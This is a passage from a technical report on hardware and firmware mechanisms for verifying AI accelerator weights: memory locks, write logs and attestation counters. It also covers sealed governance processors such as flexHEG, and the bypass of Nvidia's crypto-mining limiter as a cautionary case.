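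The lack of flips on HBM is encouraging but does not prove that HBM is immune. Researchers have produced bit flips in HBM2 chips using special equipment. The H100 and newer accelerators use later versions of HBM with error correction built into the memory chips, which can hide single flips and makes attacks harder. Neither GPUHammer nor GPUThor includes results for an H100 or B200, and GPUThor suggests that the cards that showed no flips might need more sophisticated attacks.

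## Memory regions locked by firmware

Read-only pages give a verifier little assurance because the owner's driver decides which pages are read-only. Signed firmware that the owner cannot alter could lock the weights' memory instead. If the lock applied to physical memory, mapping the weights to a second virtual address would not bypass it. Nobody appears to have built this for model weights on a commercial accelerator, but most of the parts exist.

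### From loading to unlocking

The chip would work like this:

1. It starts up and runs only firmware with a valid signature. Until a model is locked in place, the arithmetic cores run nothing but the firmware's own programs.
2. The owner's server sends the weights, and the firmware puts them in a region of physical memory.
3. The firmware locks the region, and the chip rejects every later write to it.
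4. The firmware hashes the region and checks that the hash is on the list of approved models.
5. On request, the firmware signs a report with the hash, the region's boundaries, the state of the lock, the firmware version, the verifier's random number and a counter.
6. The region stays locked until the chip resets or the firmware accepts an approved update. Both raise the counter, which keeps its value when the power is off.

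The counter does what repeated hashing cannot. Let $c(t)$ be its value at time $t$. If two reports show the approved hash, a closed lock and the same counter value, nobody unlocked the region in between:

$$c(t_1)=c(t_2)\ \Rightarrow\ W(t)=W_0 \ \text{ for every } t \text{ between } t_1 \text{ and } t_2$$

Two reports establish the continuity claim equally well whether they are a minute or a month apart. The chip has to hash the weights only once per load, which takes an A100 about 0.05 seconds for an 8.75 GB shard. However, the reports establish continuity only if the lock blocks writes from every source, the owner cannot turn the counter back, and the firmware's reports are accurate.

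The same report must also contain the hash, the lock status, and the boundaries of the region they refer to. Otherwise the owner could combine the hash of one region with proof that a different region was locked.

### What the lock has to stop

The arithmetic cores, the copy engines, the server's CPU, network cards and neighbouring accelerators can all write to HBM. Their writes pass through the chip's memory controllers after address translation, so a check there would cover them all.

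The simplest check compares the physical address of each write with the start and end of the locked region. This takes the same amount of work for a region of any size, but the weights must be contiguous in physical memory. *CloakLM* describes serving software as placing weights in large contiguous regions, whereas Gan and Ghodsi found layers scattered across memory, so the firmware might have to choose the location itself. Alternatively, the chip could keep one lock bit for each 2 MB page. An H100 has about 38,000 such pages, so the bits would take up less than 5 KB and fit on the die, where Rowhammer could not flip them.

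The lock should block write requests but still let the hardware correct flipped bits and replace failing rows. Debugging tools that can write to memory have to be off. The lock cannot prevent Rowhammer bit flips in the weights, so rehashing the weights occasionally to detect them would still be useful.

### Resets, updates and moving experts

An owner who wants to change the weights can always reset the chip. The counter records the reset but not the reason for it, and honest operators also reset chips after faults. Keeping the arithmetic cores idle until an approved model is in place reduces this problem, because the owner cannot train while the region is unlocked.

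Switching between approved models needs no new permission. The firmware unlocks the region, loads the new model, locks the region again and records both models' hashes. If the new model's hash is not on the approved list, the cores stay idle.

Mixture-of-experts models are harder to support if the operator keeps idle experts in host memory, because the firmware would have to check each expert as it arrived. A 100 MB expert takes about 1.6 milliseconds to cross PCIe 5.0. At the A100's hashing speed, the check would add 0.6 milliseconds, but a small controller that hashed 6 GB a second would take about 17 milliseconds. The operator could avoid this delay by keeping every expert in locked HBM, though this would require more chips.

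### A lock on Huawei's accelerators

*ASCEND-CC* (Dhar, Thorens and colleagues, 2024) implements something close to the loading steps. It modifies the firmware of Huawei's Ascend 910A, an accelerator with 32 GB of HBM, so that a company can run a secret model on a server it does not trust. The server first copies the encrypted model into HBM. The firmware then cuts off the server's access to that memory and confirms that the server is locked out before verifying and decrypting the weights, and the chip stops if the lock fails.

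A verifier would need the firmware to lock the weights before hashing them, because the owner could otherwise change them between the two steps.

The ASCEND-CC lock protects less than a verifier would want. It deletes the entries that let the server reach HBM over PCIe, but the accelerator's own cores can still write to the weights, and Dhar and colleagues say that training works as it did before.

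Checking and decrypting ran at up to 6.1 GB/s on the chip's four general-purpose cores. At that rate, an 8.75 GB shard would take 1.4 seconds. Deleting entries took about 2.5 microseconds per 4 KB page, or around 5 seconds for the shard. A lock on 2 MB pages would need far fewer steps. Once loaded, models with 7 to 13 billion weights generally ran less than 0.1% slower. The smallest model, with 125 million weights, ran 16% slower on very short inputs because the fixed overhead of encryption was large compared with the computation.

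The firmware also checks that the chip runs the right programs in the right order. This resembles Shavit's option of running only approved programs, but in ASCEND-CC the company that supplies the model chooses the programs.

### CASU and the memory of a microcontroller

Researchers on embedded systems have built a lock that does stop the device's own processor. De Oliveira Nunes, Jakkamsetti and colleagues (2022), in *CASU*, protect the program memory of microcontrollers, the small chips in sensors and appliances. A circuit beside the processor watches every write and the address of the instruction that the processor is executing, $a$. It resets the chip if either of two things happens:

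$$\text{a write to } P \text{ while } a \notin T \ \Rightarrow\ \text{reset}$$

$$a \notin P \ \text{ and } \ a \notin T \ \Rightarrow\ \text{reset}$$

Here $P$ is the memory that holds the authorised program, and $T$ is the trusted update code, which sits in permanent read-only memory. The first rule allows only the update code to change the program, and the second allows the processor to run only the program and the update code. The circuit also protects the record of $P$'s boundaries, since malware could otherwise move them to get around both rules.

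An update goes as follows:

1. The verifier sends a new program with a version number, a random number and a MAC. The MAC uses a secret key that the verifier shares with the device.
2. The current program stores the new one in a separate part of memory and calls the update code.
3. The update code rejects the new program if its version number is not higher than the current one or if the MAC is wrong.
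4. Otherwise, it moves the boundaries of $P$ to the new program and sends the verifier a confirmation that only a holder of the key could make.

The old program stays intact until the switch, so an interrupted update cannot leave a half-written program behind. This requires room for two copies.

CASU needs little extra hardware. On an open-source copy of a Texas Instruments microcontroller, it added 99 lookup tables, the basic logic units of a reprogrammable chip, and 34 registers, or about 5% more of each. Most of the added registers and nearly half of the added lookup tables belong to VRASED, an earlier attestation system that CASU builds on. The circuit runs alongside the processor without slowing it, and installing a 734-byte program took about 0.2 seconds. CASU's update code is only about 140 lines long, and an automated proof that the circuit follows its rules took less than a second.

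CASU's rule against modifying the program would carry over to accelerators fairly well, but its rule that every instruction must come from protected memory would not. A microcontroller can enforce the second rule because its hardware can distinguish fetching an instruction from reading data. An accelerator reads weights the same way it reads any other numbers, so it cannot enforce a similar rule for weights. CASU can therefore guarantee both that the program has not changed and that the processor runs nothing else, while a lock on weights would establish that they have not changed but not that the accelerator is using them.

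CASU also leaves physical attacks out of scope. That is a much bigger omission when the suspect owns the chip.

### The memory that Nvidia already protects

Nvidia's GPUs already lock a small part of their own memory. During start-up, the GPU sets aside a write-protected region for the firmware of the GPU System Processor. Without this protection, the server could alter the firmware after the GPU had checked its signature. The firmware takes up tens of megabytes, so even an 8.75 GB shard is more than a hundred times as large.

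The difference in size between firmware and weights matters less than who supplies them and how often they are loaded. Nvidia writes the firmware, and the GPU loads it once at start-up. The owner supplies the weights and may load a different model several times a day. Nvidia's signature is therefore enough for firmware, but a lock for weights would need a list of approved hashes and a way to update it.

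Confidential computing protects much more of the memory. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) examines how it works on the H100. One controller checks Nvidia's signatures on the firmware. Another appears to create a protected region for the workload and to sign attestation reports, using a key derived from one burned into the chip at the factory. The GPU encrypts data that crosses PCIe, but the weights must be in plaintext in HBM for it to compute with them.

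For some time, support for several GPUs was a weak point. Gu and colleagues could test only one at a time because their server did not support confidential computing across more. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, have since run it on eight B200s in one server, with encrypted NVLink connections between them. They work for the company Confidential.ai, and they compared each workload with and without protection on the same machine:

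| Workload | Slowdown |
|---|---|
| Inference on one GPU | under 1% |
| Inference on four GPUs | about 1.5% |
| Inference on eight GPUs | about 3% |
| Training on eight GPUs | 10% to 13% |

The inference figures are for well-configured software, and poor configurations have a performance penalty of 30% to 40%. Much of that penalty comes from the encrypted command channel, which adds about 12 microseconds each time the server submits work to the GPU. Software can avoid most of the delay by bundling many operations into one submission. The training penalty comes entirely from encrypting the data that the GPUs exchange. The protection also takes up a fixed 700 MB of each B200's memory, which has 183 GB available.

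Asad and Grunseid write that the weights are also encrypted in GPU memory, which contradicts both Gu and colleagues and CloakLM. Asad and Grunseid measured speed and did not audit security, so the other two sources are more reliable on this point.

### Protecting the workload from the operator

Confidential computing, like Graviton, protects a customer from the GPU's operator. The customer's software runs in a confidential virtual machine, a part of the server that the operator cannot read or alter. According to Gu and colleagues, this virtual machine has all the privileges it needs to configure the GPU.

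Locking memory regions in firmware does not stop the customer's software from changing its own weights. The training runs on the B200s rewrote the weights with all the protections switched on.

The attestation reports help somewhat because they cover the GPU and the software that the virtual machine loads at launch. A verifier could therefore insist on approved serving software that contains no training code. That software would also have to be unable to load new code later. Nothing in the GPU enforces this, so the verifier would depend on a thorough examination of the software.

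Encryption can also interfere with other checks. Baker and colleagues point out that network taps cannot read traffic between chips if confidential computing encrypts it. The owner could share the keys with devices that both sides trust, if the hardware allows it, or leave encryption off during normal operation.

A firmware lock could reuse Nvidia's signature checks, device keys and attestation reports. It would add a rule that blocks writes from the workload itself. That rule does not require encryption, so the slowdowns in the table give little indication of how much it would slow the workload.

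### Declaring where the weights are

Firmware cannot identify weights from the contents of memory, so the owner has to say where they are. Baker and colleagues outline a scheme in which the owner declares whether a workload is training or inference and which memory locations will hold the weights, the training data and the users' data. Trusted system software then checks the declaration against the code and how data moves. In training, for example, chips regularly combine their results to update the weights. Baker and colleagues list this check as an open problem because the owner can disguise the code and the data.

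The most obvious way for an owner to evade the lock is to declare an approved model, leave the locked copy idle, and compute with different weights elsewhere in HBM. Counting reads from the locked region would expose this, unless the owner had the chip read the approved weights and ignore them. If the hidden model were equally large, these extra reads would roughly halve the speed of text generation. They would slow training much less, because training does far more arithmetic per byte of weights read.

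The owner could also add chips that lack the trusted firmware to the cluster and use them for the forbidden work. Baker and colleagues suggest that each chip require its neighbours to present a certificate, signed by the verifier, showing that those neighbours run the required software.

### Who can sign new firmware

Although the owner cannot sign firmware, the manufacturer can sign any version it likes, including one that reports a lock that does not exist. It might do this by choice or because a government forced it to. Baker and colleagues want the parties to be able to revoke signing keys so that a stolen or misused key does not stay valid forever, but revocation only helps after someone has noticed the misuse.

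No update can fix a flaw in a chip's permanent start-up code, as Apple found with one of its products. Malicious firmware may also report false information about itself. To rule this out, Baker and colleagues suggest taking apart a random sample of chips and scanning the memory that stores the firmware.

The verifier would also need to understand the firmware. Gu and colleagues had to reconstruct Nvidia's design from patents, marketing material and intercepted messages, and they could not be certain which of two controllers handles attestation. A rival state would be unlikely to accept a lock whose firmware it understood so poorly. CASU's short code suggests that the lock itself could be simple enough to publish and prove correct, but it would still depend on the larger system that starts the chip and manages its memory.

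When the manufacturer fixes a flaw in the lock, a dishonest owner also has good reason to reinstall the old firmware. The chip can prevent this by recording the lowest version it will accept in fuses, tiny links that it can burn but never restore. ASCEND-CC instead lets the operator install old firmware but reveals the version in the attestation report. This works as long as the flaw is not in the code that measures the firmware.

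O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) add in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* that such hardware may have to withstand physical tampering by states. An owner who could open the chip and reset the counter would not need to break the firmware.

### Showing that the firmware kept running

An attestation report shows that the right firmware was running when the chip signed it. If the chip can also start with other firmware, the owner could switch to that after one report and switch back before the next. Baker and colleagues list several ways to rule this out:

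- A firmware update makes it impossible to turn off secure boot. Many chips let their owners turn it off, and earlier attempts to remove that option had flaws that attackers could exploit.
- A hardware counter goes up with every clock cycle that the chip runs without properly signed firmware.
- The verifier demands attestation at random moments and allows little time for the answer. This may not be possible in a data centre without an outside connection.
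- Sensors outside the chip, such as electricity meters, show that it ran without interruption.
- The verifier gives the chip a password at start-up, which the chip keeps only in memory that loses its contents without power. If the chip can no longer produce the password, it has restarted.

The counter fits a memory lock best because it needs no constant connection and records how long the chip was out of control, not just that it was. It has to be large enough not to overflow and restart from zero. At two billion cycles a second, a 32-bit counter would overflow after about two seconds, but a 64-bit counter would last almost 300 years.

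### The mining limiter

Nvidia has already tried to limit what buyers can do with its GPUs. In early 2021, miners of the cryptocurrency Ethereum were buying graphics cards that Nvidia wanted to sell to gamers. Wuebbling (2021) announced in *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine* that the new RTX 3060 would mine Ethereum at about half speed. In PC Gamer's *Nvidia says its cryptocurrency mining limiter 'cannot be hacked'*, the company said that a secure handshake between the driver, the chip and its firmware would prevent users from removing the limit.

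Nvidia's limit on Ethereum mining with the RTX 3060 lasted less than a month before the company accidentally disabled it. According to Laptop Mag's *Nvidia limits Ethereum mining for RTX 3060 again*, Nvidia released a developer driver that contained internal code for switching the limit off. Nvidia could not make the cards it had already sold reject that driver. Smith (2021), in *NVIDIA Updates GeForce RTX 3060 Ethereum Throttle*, reported that only cards shipped from mid-May would require a newer driver, and guessed that Nvidia had burned fuses in them to enforce this.

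Miners then got around the limit without Nvidia's help. By August 2021, the mining company NiceHash had restored 70% of full performance on the restricted cards, and in May 2022 it reached 100% on all but two models, according to TechPowerUp's *NiceHash Announces That They Have Fully Unlocked NVIDIA Lite Hash Rate Cards* (2022). Those two, which had a newer version of the limiter, were soon running at 90%, as Tom's Hardware's *NiceHash Announces 90% LHRv3 Unlock for RTX 3050 and 3080 12GB* reported. In October 2022, Nvidia apparently removed the limit in a new driver without mentioning it in the release notes. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Removes Hashrate Limiter for RTX 30-series LHR GPUs* (2022) attributed this to a wish to clear unsold stock.

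A memory lock's task would be easier than the limiter's in one respect, because it would only have to compare addresses. The limiter had to distinguish mining from other uses of graphics cards, and Smith reports that it looked at clues such as whether a monitor was connected. Miners also had nothing to fear from being caught, so they could share their methods openly and keep trying until something worked.

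In other respects, a lock would face a harder test than the mining restriction did, because the miners were private businesses, while an agreement has to hold against states, which could keep a successful attack secret. The manufacturer also undermined its own restriction, first by releasing code that broke it and later by abandoning it when its commercial interests changed. Parties to an agreement could guard against both by requiring several of them to approve each firmware version and having the chips reject any version without all the required signatures.

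## What a write log could record

A lock on the weights interferes whenever an operator needs to swap models or move experts. A write log allows those writes and records them for the verifier to judge later. Unlike a hash, it covers the whole period between two inspections, so it can reveal whether an owner swapped weights in and out during that time. Its strength as evidence depends on what it contains and who can alter it.

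### Four levels of detail

The most complete log would store an address and a time for every write. If the chip writes 64 bytes at a time and each log entry is 16 bytes, the log grows a quarter as fast as the data. At the H100's peak memory bandwidth of 3.35 TB/s, the log would gain 52 billion entries, or 838 GB, every second. The chip could not send this over PCIe 5.0, which carries only 64 GB/s, and storing it in HBM would fill all 80 GB in a tenth of a second. Real programs write much less than the peak, but even a tenth of the peak rate would overload the PCIe link.

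Cheaper logs leave most of this out:

| Log | Size for 80 GB of HBM | What it shows | What it hides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every write | Up to 838 GB per second | Which addresses changed, when and in what order | The values, unless the log stores those too |
| List of changed pages | 5 KB per inspection with 2 MB pages, 2.4 MB with 4 KB pages | Which pages changed since the last inspection | When and how often they changed, and whether the owner put the old contents back |
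| Time of the latest change | 8 bytes per region, or 305 KB with a time for every 2 MB page | That nothing has changed since then | All earlier changes |
| Total bytes written | 8 bytes per region | How much the chip wrote | Where in the region, when and what |

While a chip serves a model without replacing it, all four logs show that nothing has written to the weights. They differ in how useful they are after a write. For example, if a log keeps only the time of the latest write, it loses the record of a forbidden change as soon as the owner loads an approved model, so the chip has to report the old time before each load.

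At the H100's peak rate, a 64-bit byte counter would overflow and restart from zero after 64 days. Counting 64-byte writes instead would extend this to 11 years.

### RATA and the time of the latest change

*On the TOCTOU Problem in Remote Attestation* shows how much a verifier can learn from the time of the latest change alone. Its design, RATA, is for the same kind of microcontroller as CASU and also builds on VRASED, which computes a MAC over the program memory with a key that ordinary software cannot read. RATA adds a small circuit that watches the chip's memory signals. It registers a change to the program memory $P$ when

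$$(W_{en} \wedge D_{addr} \in P)\ \vee\ (DMA_{en} \wedge DMA_{addr} \in P)$$

The first half is true when the processor writes to an address in $P$, and the second when a device with direct memory access uses an address in $P$.

The variant called RATA_A needs a clock that software cannot adjust:

1. When the circuit registers a change, it copies the current time into a protected location, $L$.
2. If any software tries to write to $L$, the circuit resets the chip.
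3. When the verifier sends a challenge, the device returns the time in $L$ and a MAC over the program memory, which includes $L$.
4. The verifier accepts the report if the MAC matches the expected program and the time in $L$ is earlier than the start of the period in question.

Malware cannot hide that it was there by deleting itself, because deletion is also a write. The circuit also treats every restart as a change, because an attacker could reprogram the chip through a cable but would then have to restart it.

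Many cheap devices have no secure clock, so RATA_B uses the verifier's challenges as timestamps. After a change to the program, the circuit copies the next challenge it receives into $L$. The verifier records when it sent each challenge. If $L$ still holds Monday's challenge on Friday, the program has stayed the same since Monday's check. If $L$ holds a newer one, the program changed after the previous check, but the verifier can't determine exactly when.

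This works only if the device can tell that a challenge comes from the verifier. Otherwise malware could change the program and then send the device Monday's challenge again. The verifier must also never reuse a challenge. A single bit that marks the memory as changed would not be a secure substitute, because it has only two values and, according to the paper, an attacker could defeat it within two requests.

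The paper defines security as a game in which the attacker controls all the device's software. The verifier picks a start time $t_0$, and the attacker receives a challenge at a later time $t_{att}$. The attacker wins if the verifier accepts a report even though the memory differed from the expected program at some moment between $t_0$ and $t_{att}$. The paper proves that anyone with a real chance of winning could also forge VRASED's reports. The proof assumes that the circuit follows its rules. A model checker, a program that examines every state a circuit can reach, confirms that it does.

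| | RATA_A | RATA_B |
|---|---|---|
| Timestamp | Clock on the chip | Verifier's challenge |
| Added lookup tables, including VRASED | 26 (1.4%) | 70 (3.8%) |
| Added registers, including VRASED | 10 (1.4%) | 33 (4.8%) |
| Protected memory | 16 bytes | 64 bytes |
| Lines of verified code beyond VRASED | 127 | 182 |
| Time for automatic verification | 0.6 s | 0.8 s |

RATA also makes checking faster. Once the verifier has seen a valid report on the whole memory, later reports need to cover only $L$, which is at most 32 bytes. For 8 KB of program memory, this cuts a check from 1 second to about 50 milliseconds, according to *Towards Remotely Verifiable Software Integrity in Resource-Constrained IoT Devices* (2024). By contrast, a device that relies on repeated hashing and takes 3.6 million clock cycles to check 4 KB would have to spend almost 80% of its time on checks to be sure of catching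 malware that needs a million cycles to do its work.

### From a microcontroller to a GPU

On an accelerator, the firmware could hash a shard once after loading it and then rely on the time of the latest change:

$$W(t_1)=W_0 \ \text{ and } \ L(t_2)<t_1 \ \Rightarrow\ W(t)=W_0 \ \text{ for every } t \text{ between } t_1 \text{ and } t_2$$

This is the continuity claim, and as with a firmware lock, it costs only one hash per load.

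RATA's method for groups of devices would suit models that are split over several chips. It shows that the whole group was unchanged from the last change on any device until the verifier's first request. If eight chips finished loading between 9:00 and 9:04 and the verifier sent its requests from 17:00 onwards, all eight held the right weights from 9:04 to 17:00. An owner could not hide undeclared weights by moving them from chip to chip ahead of the checks.

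The circuit compares addresses and overwrites one stored time, so a billion writes take no more storage than one, which makes HBM's high speed easier to handle. But an accelerator's memory has many channels that work in parallel, so each would need its own circuit, and the chip would report the latest of their times. The circuits would also have to sit after address translation, like the checks for a lock. RATA avoids this requirement because its microcontroller has no virtual addresses.

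Legitimate changes are a bigger problem. A sensor's program may stay the same for months, but a server that keeps experts in host memory may write to its weight region many times a second, so the time of the latest change would always be very recent. Like CASU, RATA could not show which weights an accelerator was using, and it does not cover physical tampering.

### What processors and GPUs already record

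Server processors can log changed pages, for reasons largely unrelated to security. The hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines, needs to know which pages a virtual machine has changed, for example to copy its memory to another server while it keeps running. The hypervisor can write-protect every page and catch the first write to each. In a Linux patch, Dadhania notes that this method causes an extra fault for every changed page, and adds support for a hardware feature that avoids these faults.

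The feature is page-modification logging. Intel's processors already had it, and AMD (2026) describes a version for some of its Zen 6 processors:

1. A virtual machine writes to a page whose dirty bit, a mark in the page table, is still clear.
2. The processor checks whether its 4 KB log buffer has room for another 8-byte address.
3. If there is room, the processor logs the address of the 4 KB page, sets the dirty bit and carries out the write.
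4. If all 512 entries are full, it holds the write back and hands control to the hypervisor, which empties the buffer.

A log for weights should copy the last rule, because it stops an owner from flooding the log until entries are lost. Loading 70 GB would fill such a buffer about 33,000 times with 4 KB pages, but only 65 times with 2 MB pages. The other rules suit a verifier less well. After the first write to a page, later writes aren't logged until the hypervisor clears the dirty bit, and entries have no timestamps. The hypervisor also belongs to the owner, who could discard the buffer's contents.

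Existing GPUs do not support dirty bits for their own memory, according to *PhoenixOS* (2024), a system for saving the state of running GPU programs. *PhoenixOS* imitates dirty bits in software by predicting which blocks of memory each program will write to.

*Concordia* (Gan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes software that finds changed pages by comparison instead, to help language-model servers recover from failures. The software keeps a second copy of a memory region on the GPU, compares the two in 4 KB pages, and sends only the changed pages to the server. For a 256 MB region on a recent Nvidia workstation GPU, the comparison took 0.53 milliseconds. Copying the region to the CPU and comparing it there took about 111 milliseconds, though with slow Python code.

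At the same speed, comparing 70 GB of weights would take about 0.14 seconds, but the second copy would need another 70 GB of memory. The comparison would also miss any page that the owner had changed and then restored, so it is closer to a hash than to a true log. Concordia treats the weights as fixed and looks for changes only in the key-value cache, adapters and other working data.

Nvidia's GPUs have hardware access counters, but these count the GPU's accesses to the server's memory over PCIe. In *Observability-aided GPU Memory Oversubscription*, B, Shah and Basu (2026) say there are about 256 of these counters and call counting HBM accesses at terabytes per second "challenging and possibly unrealistic". They work around this by moving one 64 KB page out of a 2 MB region into the server's memory. If the GPU uses the region, it will probably access this page too, and a counter will register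 the access.

The trick could help a verifier check whether the chip is using the approved weights. Sampling 256 pages would move only 17 MB out of HBM, and fetching them over PCIe would add about 0.3 milliseconds to the 20 milliseconds each token takes. However, the owner's driver would choose the pages and collect the counts.

### Counters that the owner can reset

Other counters do cover the GPU's own memory. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that an H100 already counts memory accesses, arithmetic operations, and traffic over NVLink and PCIe. It describes adapting these counters as the cheapest way to meter a chip, but also the weakest against a dishonest owner, because Nvidia designed them for debugging and left them accessible through firmware interfaces.

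Monfared and colleagues object more bluntly that anyone with full control of the server can reset, forge or suppress the counters, and that the H100 has no sealed log to replace them. The access counters are equally exposed, since Nvidia's driver code includes a function that clears them all at once.

O'Gara and colleagues respond by proposing secure meters. These would count much the same things, including the volume of memory transfers, but users could reset them only at agreed times, such as when a licence is renewed. The whole path from the meter to the signed report also needs protection, because a secure module will sign whatever number it receives, even a false one. O'Gara and colleagues leave open how to build such meters into a chip. A separate meter for the weight region would also need a protected record of that region's boundaries, which ordinary performance counters lack.

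### Inference and training in bytes

The 70-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama 3 has the shape used in the earlier examples, so its cache grows by 163,840 numbers per token, or about 328 KB at two bytes per number. A group of eight chips that processes 5,000 tokens a second therefore writes 1.6 GB of cache per second, none of it to the weight region.

Conventional mixed-precision training does most of its arithmetic with two-byte numbers but keeps a more precise copy of the weights for the updates. One step rewrites the following:

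| Data | Bytes per weight | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Working weights | 2 | 140 GB |
| High-precision copy | 4 | 280 GB |
| Adam's two running averages | 8 | 560 GB |
| All weights and optimiser state | 14 | 980 GB |

The gradients add another 140 GB, which brings the total to the 1.12 TB given earlier. The inference service would need ten minutes to write 980 GB of cache.

Yet a training step can take minutes too. Suppose sixteen H100s, enough to hold the training state, process 4 million tokens per step at 40% of their peak speed. Training takes about six operations per weight per token, so each step takes around 260 seconds, and writing the 980 GB over that time averages 3.7 GB/s. If the same chips ran two copies of the inference service, they would write 3.3 GB/s of cache. Smaller steps would raise the training figure, but an owner who wanted training to look like inference could choose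 large ones.

The total volume of writes is therefore poor evidence of training. Their location is clearer evidence, because only the training run overwrites the working weights.

### Adapters, model swaps and long prompts

Adapter training removes this difference. An owner could train a small adapter for Llama 3, with about 33 million weights, that adds two thin matrices, 16 numbers wide, to the query and value calculations in every layer. Each training step rewrites 14 bytes per adapter weight, or 459 MB in total, which is as much as the cache for 1,400 tokens. All of this data can sit outside the weight region.

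A detailed log might still show a pattern, because training keeps rewriting the same addresses while the cache fills new ones. But inference software also reuses cache memory when conversations end, and an owner could move the adapter to new addresses after each training step.

Frequent model swaps cause false alarms. Loading a 70 GB model writes 70 GB to the weight region. If each of the two services on the sixteen chips loads a different model about every four minutes, they write about as many bytes to their weight regions as the training run does. Neither a byte counter nor the time of the latest change can distinguish these swaps from training.

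A hash of the new contents can distinguish a training update from the loading of an approved model, because the result of a new training step is not on the approved list. A useful log would therefore record the time of each change and the hash of the result, and the firmware would keep the chip from computing until it had made the entry. Recording which part of the chip made each write would also help, since models are loaded through copy engines while the arithmetic cores compute the updates. But an owner could have the cores write the updates elsewhere and then use a copy engine to move them into the weight memory.

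Processing a long prompt writes to memory much faster than ordinary conversation does, because the chip handles many tokens at once. A prompt of 100,000 tokens adds 33 GB to the cache. If eight chips process it at 20,000 tokens a second, they write 6.6 GB of cache per second, four times the rate in the earlier example.

Intermediate results add far more. For 8,192 tokens processed together, a single array with 8,192 numbers per token is 134 MB, too large for the caches on the die, so it has to go to HBM. If each layer writes ten such arrays, the chips write 13 MB per token, or 262 GB/s. They would write more than 980 GB in under four seconds without changing any weights. On a counter of all the chip's writes, this would look like intensive training, but a log of writes to the weight region would stay empty.

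### Keeping the log honest

The chip has little permanent memory, so the owner's server would probably store the log. A hash chain makes later edits visible. Each entry $e_n$ gets a hash that also depends on the one before it:

$$h_n = \mathcal{H}(h_{n-1} \,\|\, e_n)$$

Here $\|$ means joining the two pieces of data. Changing an old entry changes every hash after it, but the owner could recompute them all, so the chip has to sign each new hash with a key the owner cannot use.

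The owner could also cut off the end of the log and present an older version with valid signatures. A monotonic counter, which can only go up, prevents this if the chip includes its value in every entry and every report. If the counter stands at 500 and the log ends at entry 480, twenty entries are missing.

The counter must survive a loss of power, even if the owner times it to interrupt an update. O'Gara and colleagues suggest keeping the value in fast memory, saving it to flash memory about once an hour, and using a capacitor to power one last save when the supply fails. The saves are infrequent because flash memory wears out. A cell that withstands 100,000 rewrites would last 28 hours at one save per second but 11 years at one per hour. The chip could also round the counter up whenever it starts. The log would then have no entries for some numbers, so it would have to mark each restart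 to explain the gap.

Receipts from the verifier prevent the owner from rewriting earlier log entries, even with a stolen key. The chip regularly sends its latest hash to the verifier, which returns a signed receipt with the time, and the chip adds this to the log. Any entry after the receipt must be more recent than it. Receipts also reduce the need for a trustworthy clock on the chip, much as the verifier's challenges do in RATA_B.

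The chip should send a hash even when nothing has changed. Otherwise the verifier could not tell whether nothing had changed or the owner had switched off logging. The owner can still block the messages and blame the network, so an agreement would have to say how long a chip may keep running without a receipt from the verifier.

### What the log discloses

A write log can reveal a lot about the owner's business. Anyone who knows the shape of the model can divide the volume of cache writes by 328 KB to get the number of tokens processed, then use that to estimate demand and perhaps revenue. The times of model loads show when a company releases a new version, which models its customers prefer and how often its chips fail. An observer might also get a hint of what people are asking about from a record of which experts a server fetches. A full list of addresses could expose the model's design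 and the length of its conversations.

O'Gara and colleagues warn that such leaks could speed up an AI race, because developers would learn from one another's breakthroughs. Even the fear of leaks could have that effect. The information is more sensitive when the chips do government or military work. They also cite the Clipper chip, which the US National Security Agency developed in the 1990s with a built-in way for the government to listen to calls. Companies never adopted it widely, partly because of concerns about privacy and security flaws.

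They recommend disclosing only narrowly specified data, with the owner's knowledge, and enforcing rules on the chip where possible so that less data has to leave it. For weights, the firmware itself could compare each load with the approved list. It would then report only that every change since the last receipt ended in an approved model, along with the latest hash in the chain. The verifier would not learn which models ran or how many tokens they produced. The owner would keep the detailed log and would have to disclose particular entries if the verifier had reason to question them. Because the verifier would already hold a later hash, the owner could not rewrite those entries beforehand without being detected.

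## Governance hardware that could watch or block writes

The locks and logs described so far would run on controllers that the accelerator's manufacturer designed, with code that the manufacturer signs. A rival state has little reason to trust either. Several researchers therefore propose sealing the accelerator in with a separate processor whose design both sides can examine. The processor's position largely determines how much a verifier could learn about the weights, because some positions expose every write to memory and others almost none.

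### A processor, a sealed case and shared control of the rules

The most detailed proposal is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, combine three elements:

- A guarantee processor with a published design reads the accelerator's data and instructions. It can sign a statement such as "training this model took fewer than X operations" without revealing the exact number.
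- A secure enclosure surrounds the accelerator, its memory and the guarantee processor. If sensors detect tampering, the device erases its secret keys. It can also destroy the accelerator.
- An update process lets only agreed parties change the rules. These could be the owner alone or a quorum of states. The processor could also block the accelerator unless it receives a firmware update every three months or so.

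Enforcement is optional. An owner could use the processor only to prove claims about past work, or the parties could load a rule that the chip must obey, such as one allowing only approved weights in a certain region of memory.

Publishing the design does not show that a factory built it faithfully. Petrie and Aarne suggest scanning randomly chosen chips and comparing them with the design, or running the checks on reprogrammable chips, whose regular structure is easier to inspect. Another option is to fit three processors from different manufacturers and let them vote, though one compromised processor might be enough to sabotage the accelerator. Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* that no single technique provides enough protection, and they recommend combining several.

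The enclosure has to let out up to 1,200 watts of heat for a B200 while keeping tools away from the chip. A common way to detect tampering is to embed a mesh of fine wires in the walls and measure its electrical properties, which change when someone drills through. An enclosure that shows lasting signs of tampering is enough for a verifier who only needs to learn about cheating. Stopping an owner who no longer cares about getting caught takes more, such as a capacitor that burns out the chip with excess voltage. Petrie and Aarne found four devices with the highest rating under FIPS 140, a US security standard, and knew of no publicly reported break of any of them. They still think a state could probably defeat the best current enclosures.

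Sealing a whole rack is quicker to develop than sealing each chip, but racks need repairs. Petrie and Aarne cite a Meta training run on 16,000 H100s that was interrupted 466 times in 54 days, mostly by hardware faults. At that rate, a sealed rack of 72 chips would be interrupted about every 26 days. Many faults need only a restart, and spare chips inside the enclosure could cover some of the others.

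### From the 2024 memo to late 2026

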